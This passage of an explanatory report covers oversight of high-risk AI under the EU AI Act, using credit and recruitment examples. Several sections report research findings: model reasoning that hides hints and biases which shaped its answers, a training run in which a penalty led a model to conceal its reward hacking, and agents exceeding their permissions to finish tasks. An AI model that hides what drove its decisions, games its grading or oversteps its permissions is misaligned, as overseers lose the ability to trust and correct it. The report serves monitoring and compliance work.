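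The word "affects" is also ambiguous, because it could cover any change to compliance or only harmful ones. Retraining that restores accuracy from 86% to 91% improves compliance. If only harmful changes counted, the provider could release the retrained model without a new assessment. But to know that the change is harmless, the provider would have to test accuracy, errors by group and explanations, which is much of the work of an assessment.

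The provider of a credit model carries out any new conformity assessment itself. If a notified body issued a certificate under the Act's own procedure, the provider must tell that body about changes that could affect compliance. The notified body decides whether the changes require a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate.

A bank that retrains a purchased model on its own borrowers' data may be making a substantial modification, which would make the bank the provider under Article 25(1)(b). The original provider must then help the bank, for example by supplying technical documentation, information about known failure modes and access for testing.

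### Planning changes in advance

A provider can avoid repeated assessments by describing future retraining in the first one. Article 43(4) exempts documented, predetermined changes to systems that continue to learn after release. A model that the provider retrains once a year arguably does not continue to learn, but Article 3(23) leads to the same result, because a planned change is not a substantial modification. Annex IV requires a detailed description of such changes and of how the system will remain compliant, so "retrain when necessary" would not be enough. A plan for the credit model might contain:

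| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Permitted change | New parameters from the last 36 months of loans, with the same inputs, purpose and type of model |
| Trigger | Once a year, or when defaults exceed predictions by two percentage points |
| Tests before release | Calibration slope between 0.9 and 1.1, no group's error rate up by more than one point, explanation checks passed |
| If a test fails | No release under the plan |
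| Notice | Deployers receive the new accuracy figures and known weaknesses 30 days before release |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more formal version for medical devices, the predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022. The plan, which the manufacturer submits with the device, describes the planned modifications, the method for developing, testing and releasing them, and their benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

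The main difference is that the FDA reviews the plan before the manufacturer relies on it, whereas the provider of a European credit model assesses its own plan, and an authority might not read it until something has gone wrong. The European procedure is faster but gives the provider less certainty, because the authority could decide that the plan was too vague to cover the change. The difference is smaller for European medical devices that a notified body assesses.

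Even a well-planned change to one system can cause problems in another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and a second, from a different vendor, to monitor them for deterioration afterwards. The second system sets looser alarm thresholds for patients the first rates as low-risk. When the first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan declared in advance, the second system may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Article 72(2) requires monitoring to include interactions with other AI systems where relevant, so the first vendor should find out who uses its scores.

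### Older systems and the incentive to repair

Most systems already on the market are exempt from the high-risk rules until their design changes significantly. A recital of the Act equates such a change with a substantial modification, a term that excludes changes the provider planned in the initial conformity assessment. An older system has never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so none of its changes can be excluded this way. On a strict reading, every retraining that affects compliance therefore brings the system under the high-risk rules. On a milder reading, new parameters do not change the design, and only a new architecture, new inputs or a new purpose would count. The word "designs" in Article 111(2) supports the milder reading.

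The strict reading would discourage some repairs, especially where a model's errors harm people outside the company. Suppose retraining an old credit model would bring it under the Act, at a cost of €300,000. If the model approves too many people who default, the lender loses money every month and will probably retrain it anyway. But if it wrongly refuses 42 people a month, the lender loses only the profit on those loans, while the applicants go without credit, so the lender may decide not to retrain.

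Data protection and discrimination law limit this effect because they apply however old the model is. Exempting all retraining would also be a mistake, since a provider could then replace a model piece by piece and never come under the Act. The milder reading largely avoids both problems, and the Commission could adopt it in its planned guidelines on substantial modification, which the AI Office was still developing in June 2026, according to Schnurr.

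### What to redo after retraining

Suppose the provider retrains the credit model after the default rate for high debt and long employment has risen to 30%. The new model predicts 0.30 for this group and makes the same predictions as before for the other three. This single change affects every part of the oversight system:

| Item | What changed | What to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | The old scores include no prediction of 0.30, so a comparison would raise an alarm at once | Collect new reference scores, but keep the old input data for comparison |
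| Thresholds | The model refuses 50% of an equal mix of applicants instead of 25% | Recalculate the alarm thresholds and review the refusal limit |
| Explanation checks | Attributions and counterfactuals differ, even for some unchanged predictions | Repeat the faithfulness and stability tests |
| Instructions for use | The declared accuracy and known weaknesses are out of date | Issue a new version that names the model version |
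| Overseer training | Officers have twice as many refusals to review and know the old model's weaknesses | Explain the change and repeat the test with planted errors |

The applicant with high debt and short employment still has a prediction of 0.34, but her attribution for debt rises from 9.25 points to 10.5 and her attribution for employment falls from 6.25 to 2.5. Long employment would no longer get her the loan, because the prediction would fall only to 0.30. If the lender has told earlier applicants that long employment would get them the loan, it must decide whether to honour that advice.

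Confirming the repair can take days or years. After supplier B restores the missing dates, the share of its applicants with short employment should return to about 50%, and one week's 77 applications are enough to tell this from 75%. The retrained model is harder to confirm because the lender now refuses people with high debt and long employment, and it can't see whether they would have repaid unless it approves some of them as an experiment.

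## Systems built on language models

The credit model had two inputs, always returned the same prediction for the same inputs, and belonged to its provider. Systems built on language models often differ in all three ways. Suppose a software company sells employers a tool that summarises job applications, scores each one from 0 to 100 and ranks them. Recruitment is one of the uses in Annex III, so the tool is high-risk. The software company is the provider, the employer is the deployer, and the recruiter who uses the ranking is the overseer. The tool's language model belongs to another company, the supplier, and the provider's software sends each application to the model over the internet.

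Job applications are free text, so they have no columns whose values the provider can count. Two applicants may describe the same experience as "led a team of twelve" and "was responsible for a dozen colleagues". Shapley values need background data to stand in for a missing input, and it is hard to choose a stand-in for a paragraph of a cover letter. The provider can still delete a sentence and see whether the score changes, but it has to allow for scores that vary even when the text stays the same.

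They do so for two reasons, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and usually draws each token at random. If zᵢ is the model's raw score for token i, the probability of drawing it is

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Near zero, the token with the highest raw score almost always wins, so a low temperature removes most of the randomness. The remainder comes from the servers. The raw scores shift slightly depending on which other requests a server processes at the same time and which chips it uses.

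Suppose an applicant's score averages 72 over many runs, with a standard deviation of 4, and the employer invites everyone who scores at least 70. In a single run, this applicant has a 31% chance of scoring below 70. If the tool averages five runs, the chance falls to 13%, but averaging won't correct a model that consistently scores the applicant too low. The provider should measure how much scores vary between runs before release and show scores that are too close to separate as tied.

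### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and almost any model will give reasons if asked. A recruiter can understand a reason such as "limited leadership experience" without training, while most people would need training to read a Shapley chart. But the text may leave out factors that affected the candidate's score.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues put misleading cues into prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The cues systematically changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning did not mention them.

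Even models trained to reason at length often fail to mention what influenced their answers. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked two such models each question twice, once with a hint pointing to a particular answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Young reports that it did in 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning that omitted the hint was longer on average, so length is not evidence that the reasoning includes what influenced the answer.

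Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions with hints towards wrong answers. When a hint influenced an answer, the reasoning acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model, and larger models were not clearly better. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, almost twice Anthropic's figure. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. A supplier's faithfulness percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

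Young also found that models acknowledged the hint least often (35.5%) when the hint was that they had given the same answer before, and most often (79.4%) when it came from unauthorised access to the answer key. In recruitment, a note that the applicant did well in an earlier round is closer to the first kind of hint. Young's keyword search found the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The recruiter normally sees the final answer, so the provider should also store the reasoning wherever the supplier returns it.

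The closest evidence for the recruitment tool comes from *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks gave language models real résumés and changed only the names, to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models treated the candidates almost equally. When the prompts also contained realistic details about the employer, interview rates differed by up to 12%, in favour of Black and female candidates. Neither a keyword search nor a review by another language model found any written justification that mentioned race or gender. Karvonen and Marks also examined the 63 résumés on which the decision of one reasoning model, Claude 4 Sonnet, changed with the name, and found no mention there either.

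These models are several generations old, and the size and direction of the bias may differ today. The method is still useful because it found bias that reading the reasons one at a time would have missed, and a provider can send the same application under two names without access to the model's internals.

Reading many of them together might have caught it. *Thought Branches*, a 2025 paper that used the same kind of task, grouped the sentences in the reasoning into 16 clusters. One cluster, for example, might contain sentences saying that a candidate is overqualified. The presence or absence of these sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision, although the result was statistically significant for only five of eight résumés. The provider could therefore count how often each reason appears for men and women with matched applications. This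 is consistent with an argument by Baker and colleagues, summarised by Young, that written reasoning can be informative for monitoring even if it does not mirror the computation.

Asking a model for reasons can also change its decision. In one of Karvonen and Marks's settings, the bias disappeared when the models had to reason before answering, then returned when the prompt told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) therefore tests anonymised résumés both with and without a request for a short rationale. A provider that adds explanations to a tool it tested without them has to repeat the tests.

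Training can make a model more likely to omit information from its written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty affected the written reasoning. The run involved reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how its work is graded. Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run where the grading process could no longer see the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the omissions.

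A recruitment software company could make the same mistake by training its model never to mention age in its reasons, because the model may still use age. It would be better to penalise the model for giving different scores to applications that differ only in age, and not to train on its reasons.

Reasoning texts may become less useful as models improve. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. For now, "reasons stated by the model" is a more accurate label for this text on the recruiter's screen than "why this applicant scored 72".

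### Citations to the application

The tool can also attach a passage from the application to each sentence of its summary. Software can check that the passage exists by searching the application for the exact words. The recruiter can then check in seconds whether the passage supports the sentence. The maze experiments suggest that explanations this easy to check may reduce overreliance, though the employer would still need to test this with its own recruiters.

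A correct citation doesn't show why the model selected that passage or what it left out. For example, a summary might contain the line "no employment from 2021 to 2023" and correctly cite the dates in the CV, but omit the applicant's explanation two pages later that she ran a charity with 40 volunteers in those years. The summary would be misleading even if every citation in it were correct. The only reliable way to find such omissions is for someone to read a sample of applications in full.

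A citation also does not prove that the passage affected the score. To test that, the provider can delete the passage and run the model again, as in the earlier tests that altered the highest-ranked inputs. With a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, comparing one run with the passage to one without it would reveal little. If the provider averages ten runs with the passage and ten without it, the difference has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a change of less than 3.5 points may be due to chance. Twenty runs per passage are too many for every applicant but practical for a sample of applicants or for investigating a complaint.

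### Looking inside the model

A language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, as it turns input text into output text. Tools that read or change these activations could in principle show what the model's written reasons omit. These tools require access to the model itself. A provider has that access if it runs a downloaded model on its own servers, but usually not if it rents one over the internet.

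Karvonen and Marks used such access to reduce the bias they had found. For each layer of the model, they took the average activations for two groups, such as male and female candidates, and calculated the direction u from one average to the other. They then changed every activation v that the model computed:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) · u

Here v · u measures how far v lies along the direction u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, every applicant has the midpoint value on this measure, so the model has much less information about gender to use. In four open models, this usually reduced differences in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. It also reduced bias from college names, which anonymising a CV would leave in place. Scores on a broad knowledge test fell by less than half a point for two models, and by 1.1 and 3.7 points for the other two.

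This method corrects a model more than it explains a decision, but it also gives evidence about causes. If neutralising gender changes an applicant's result, information linked to gender probably contributed to it. Finding gender in the activations is much weaker evidence. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found that tests of a model's outputs often underestimate the distinctions its activations encode, so output tests could miss bias. But *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) points out that a model can detect demographic information without using it in the recommendation. An auditor therefore has to change the activations and check whether the recommendation changes.

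Much of the debate in 2026 was about which unit of a model to study. A neuron is one of the small units whose outputs make up the model's activations. Researchers had long thought that most neurons mix unrelated concepts, so they trained second models, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons work as well as the features these second models learn for describing a computation with few parts. In October, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire went further in an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) in one open model have one main job. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and notes that the figure depends on what counts as one job.

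*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published by Anthropic, supports part of this. It examines what neurons contribute to the output instead of what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. For instance, one neuron adds the name "John" whether the prompt is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper or about who wrote one of the Gospels. Studying only the inputs would make this neuron appear to have two functions, although it contributes the same name to the output in both cases.

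Each decision uses so many neurons that a recruiter would not have a readable explanation even if every neuron were readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. Larger models need more neurons, but a smaller share of their total, and the largest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about twenty times as many as the smallest. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

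Recruiters cannot use these tools today. The most relevant design, the Causal Auditor in *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity*, would let a reviewer compare two matched résumés and test which internal concepts affected the result, but it is speculative. In a second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used neurons to help an auditor find hidden behaviours in modified models. They also used neurons to detect harmful text, though classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better. A provider that runs an open model could try similar methods in its own audits, alongside the name-swapping test, but it would be premature to rely on them as the explanation that Article 14 calls for.

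### Four sources of drift

The recruitment tool can change even if the software company never touches its code:

| What changes | Example | Who is likely to know first |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | Someone adds "recommend only outstanding candidates" | Provider, or employer if it can edit the prompt |
| Retrieved documents, which the software looks up and adds to the prompt | The employer rewrites its page on company culture | Employer |
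| User behaviour | Applicants start writing their letters with AI, or recruiters stop opening applications below rank 20 | Recruiters |
| The supplier's model | An update, or a fault in the supplier's servers | Supplier |

Small changes to prompts and documents can have large effects. When Karvonen and Marks added a description of Meta's culture from its public careers page to the prompt, three leading models that had been nearly unbiased in yes-or-no decisions showed a racial bias of 6% to 9%. The bias persisted after they removed the page's language about diversity, which they had suspected was the cause. A provider could hardly have predicted this from reading the page. Providers should therefore give every prompt and retrieved document a version number, record these numbers with each output, and rerun their tests whenever a prompt or document changes.

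Changes in user behaviour that look harmless can cause concept drift. If most applicants use AI to polish their letters, the letters may become more fluent and more alike, and the quality of the writing will reveal less about the applicant. Statistical tests for data drift can still run on features the software can count, such as length, language and the share of applications without dates, but they might not catch this change. A recruiter may notice sooner that the letters all sound the same.

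### When the supplier changes the model

The supplier may change its model without telling the provider. Chen, Zaharia and Zou raised this issue in 2023 in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?". They tracked changes by examining the text of ChatGPT's answers, which takes many requests to do reliably.

Later incidents show that customers have reason to check. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to one model (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). That year, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on X also ran with altered instructions three times. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of these incidents and a bad update for the third.

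The usual protection is version pinning, which means requesting a specific version of the model instead of the newest one. It prevents planned upgrades from arriving unannounced, but the provider has to trust the supplier not to change the pinned version, and a server fault can still change the outputs. The supplier will also eventually retire old versions, so the provider will still need a replacement, but pinning gives it time to test one.

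In 2025, Chauvin and his colleagues published a cheap way to check whether a language model has changed. The provider sends the model the single letter "x" several times, asks for one token in reply, and records the log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible token. It repeats this later and compares the averages. It then shuffles the results between the two sets to test whether the difference could be due to chance, as in the MMD test for data drift. The method detected changes as small as one step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 and $332 for two other methods.

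They then checked 189 addresses where ten companies serve models every hour for more than four months, and found 37 likely changes. Only 23% of the addresses they could reach on OpenRouter, a widely used gateway, return log probabilities.

The 2026 paper offers a method for the rest, based on "border inputs", short texts for which two tokens are almost equally likely to begin the model's answer. Even at the lowest temperature, the model alternates between the two. After a slight change to the model, it usually gives the same one every time, so the provider can test for changes by checking whether the answers still vary. For most commercial models, fewer than 1,500 requests were enough to find such inputs. Companies that buy access through a reseller have another reason to test, because the reseller might supply a different model from the one it advertises. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What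 It Claims?* (2026) addresses this problem.

These methods detect that something has changed but not whether it matters to applicants. An alarm should therefore trigger a test on real work.

### A version check on 500 frozen cases

For that test, the provider keeps a fixed set of applications together with the exact prompts and documents the model received. Suppose it has 500, and experienced recruiters have agreed for each whether the applicant should reach the shortlist. The provider runs the old and new versions of the model on all of them:

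| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 425 | 25 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 40 |

Accuracy has fallen from 90% to 87%. If the provider treated these figures as coming from two separate samples, a fall this large would not be significant (p ≈ 0.14). But both versions judged the same applications, and the 465 cases on which they did equally well cannot show which is better. McNemar's test uses only the other 35. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be as likely to be newly right as newly wrong. The statistic is

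(25 − 10)² / (25 + 10) = 6.4

which is above 3.84, the threshold for significance at the 5% level. An exact calculation gives a probability of 1.7% for a split at least this uneven. The fall in accuracy is probably between 0.7 and 5.3 percentage points, so the provider should stay with the old version for now if it can.

Someone should also read the 35 cases. If 12 of the 25 newly wrong applicants had taken parental leave, the provider has a more serious problem than a three-point drop in accuracy. A group that makes up 5% of applicants has only about 25 cases in the set, so the provider should add cases for the groups it is most concerned about. McNemar's test also works for matched applications, one under a man's name and one under a woman's. The provider compares how often only the man is shortlisted with how often only the woman is.

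Variation between runs can make the check misleading. Suppose the provider built its set only from cases the old version got right, and 4% of answers change from one run to the next. Running the same model again would produce about 20 newly wrong cases and no newly right ones, giving a statistic of 20 even though the model had not changed. The provider should choose cases without looking at the model's answers and run both versions afresh, several times per case if possible. If the supplier has already withdrawn the old version, the provider has to use stored answers, which is a good reason to store several for each case.

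A frozen test set also becomes outdated as jobs and applications change. The provider can add recent cases every few months while keeping a core of the original cases for comparison over time. Real applications contain personal data, so the provider needs a legal basis for keeping them or should use invented ones.

### Human reviewers and model graders

Between version checks, people should review a random sample of live results. They should read each application before seeing its score, and the sample must include applicants the tool ranked low. Suppose the tool shortlists 200 of 2,000 applicants a month, and reviewers read 100 shortlisted applications and 100 of the rest. They disagree with the tool's result on 5 of the shortlisted applications and 8 of the others. Scaled to all applicants, that is 10 errors among the 200 and 144 among the 1,800, or 7.7% overall. Reviewers who read only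 shortlisted applications would have reported a 5% error rate and missed the applicants wrongly denied an interview.

Reading 200 applications at ten minutes each takes over 33 hours, so many companies use a second language model as a grader. It can assess every summary at a small cost, but its errors distort the measured rate of bad summaries. Suppose the grader flags 90% of bad summaries and 5% of good ones. If 4% of summaries are bad, it flags 8.4%, more than twice the true rate. If a change in the supplier's model then doubles the share of bad summaries to 8%, the flagged share rises only to 11.8%, so the provider sees an increase of about 40% instead of 100%.

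It can correct for this if it knows the grader's error rates:

true rate = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate) = (11.8% − 5%) / (90% − 5%) = 8%

Those rates have to come from summaries that people have also reviewed, so a grader reduces human review but doesn't replace it. The grader is also a language model that its supplier may change. The provider should pin its version too, preferably choose one from a different supplier, and remeasure its error rates regularly.

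Young's study shows how much can depend on the choice of grader. Two automatic methods judged the same 10,276 answers. One searched for keywords and passed unclear cases to a panel of three models, while the other used a single model throughout:

| Hint | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel | Acknowledged, by single model |
|---|---|---|
| An expert's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 68.6% | 35.5% |
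| An answer key in the question's metadata | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| All cases | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Part of the gap comes from different definitions. The keyword search counts any mention of the hint, whereas the single model had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The methods also rank models differently, with Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12 by one method and seventh by the other. Young compared the methods with each other but not with human labels, so the study cannot show which is more accurate. A provider that buys a grading service should ask for its error rates on human-labelled cases of the same kind.

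### If the tool can act

Some recruitment tools go beyond ranking and work as agents, taking steps on their own such as searching the web, sending invitations or updating records. *Agent Drift* (2026) argues that the usual drift measures suit agents poorly because there is often no single right outcome to compare with and their behaviour has many dimensions.

Detectors made for agents are at an early stage. *Nautilus Compass* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.92 on synthetic data for a detector of unwanted changes in an agent's behaviour. At the time, the detector was used only by its authors and in one small private deployment, so there was no long-term evidence from real use.

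The agent may also exceed its permissions while doing its job well. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examined 600 runs in which agents exceeded their permissions. Three model graders classified 85.4% of the first violations as steps that advanced the task, with no sign of a mistake. A monitor that tracks only task completion would count many such runs as successes. The graders' agreement on why the agents had failed was hardly better than chance (a kappa of 0.085, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

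Checking permissions with ordinary software is therefore safer than checking them with another language model. The employer can list the permitted actions, such as reading applications and drafting invitations, and have the software block and log everything else, including sending the invitations. The provider can then use the number of blocked attempts per week as an indicator for comparing versions.

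### What the written agreement should secure

Almost everything the provider needs for these checks depends on the supplier. Under Article 25(4), as amended by Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the provider of a high-risk system and a third party that supplies a component must specify in writing "the necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The amended paragraph expressly includes suppliers of AI models. For the recruitment tool, the agreement could cover:

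- how long each pinned version stays available, and how much notice the supplier gives before withdrawing it;
- notice of changes to the model or servers that could affect outputs, and of known faults;
- access to log probabilities and to the written reasoning;
- permission to run altered and matched applications as tests;
- help with an investigation, including tests on activations that the supplier carries out itself.

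Under the article, what is necessary depends on "the generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider can argue convincingly that notice of changes and a pinned version meet this standard. Direct access to activations probably does not meet it yet, because the methods that use them are still experimental. Since the obligation applies to both parties, a small software company can cite it to challenge a large supplier's standard terms. However, the article has no provision for cases where the two cannot agree.

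Third parties that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the requirement for a written agreement, but the exemption excludes general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. Read literally, the Act still requires a provider that downloads an open language model to have a written agreement with the model's developer. In practice, the licence may be the only document between them, and it is unlikely to oblige the developer to help. However, the provider has the model's weights and can run most of the tests itself.

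An employer that asks a general chatbot to rank applicants, instead of using the recruitment tool, may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1) because it has given the chatbot a high-risk purpose. Under Article 25(2), the chatbot's maker would normally have to give the employer the same help that a bank gets when it retrains a purchased model. The maker has no such duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, so the employer should check the terms of use first.

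### Which authority supervises the system

Under the amended Article 75, the European Commission's AI Office has exclusive competence to supervise a system based on a general-purpose model if the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the model.

| Arrangement | Who supervises the tool's provider | Who supervises an unrelated employer using it |
|---|---|---|
| A software company builds the tool on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
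| The model's developer sells its own recruitment tool | AI Office | National authority |
| The tool is part of a very large online platform, as designated under EU law | AI Office | National authority |

The rule for systems that share a developer with their model has exceptions, including products under Annex I, critical infrastructure, the administration of justice and some systems provided by banks. The European Union explains in recital 31 that national authorities should remain responsible particularly where a sector already has its own supervision.

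In the first arrangement, the Commission still supervises the general-purpose model. If an unannounced update to the model makes the software company's tool less accurate, the national authority can require the company to correct the tool, while questions about the model's compliance go to the Commission. The company will need records of when the model changed, which the hourly checks can also provide.

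In the second arrangement, the provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office instead of a national authority. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to act, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. At 2,000 applications a month, the tool could rank another 8,000 people in that time. If the employer has reason to think the tool presents a risk, it must suspend use without waiting for that reply.
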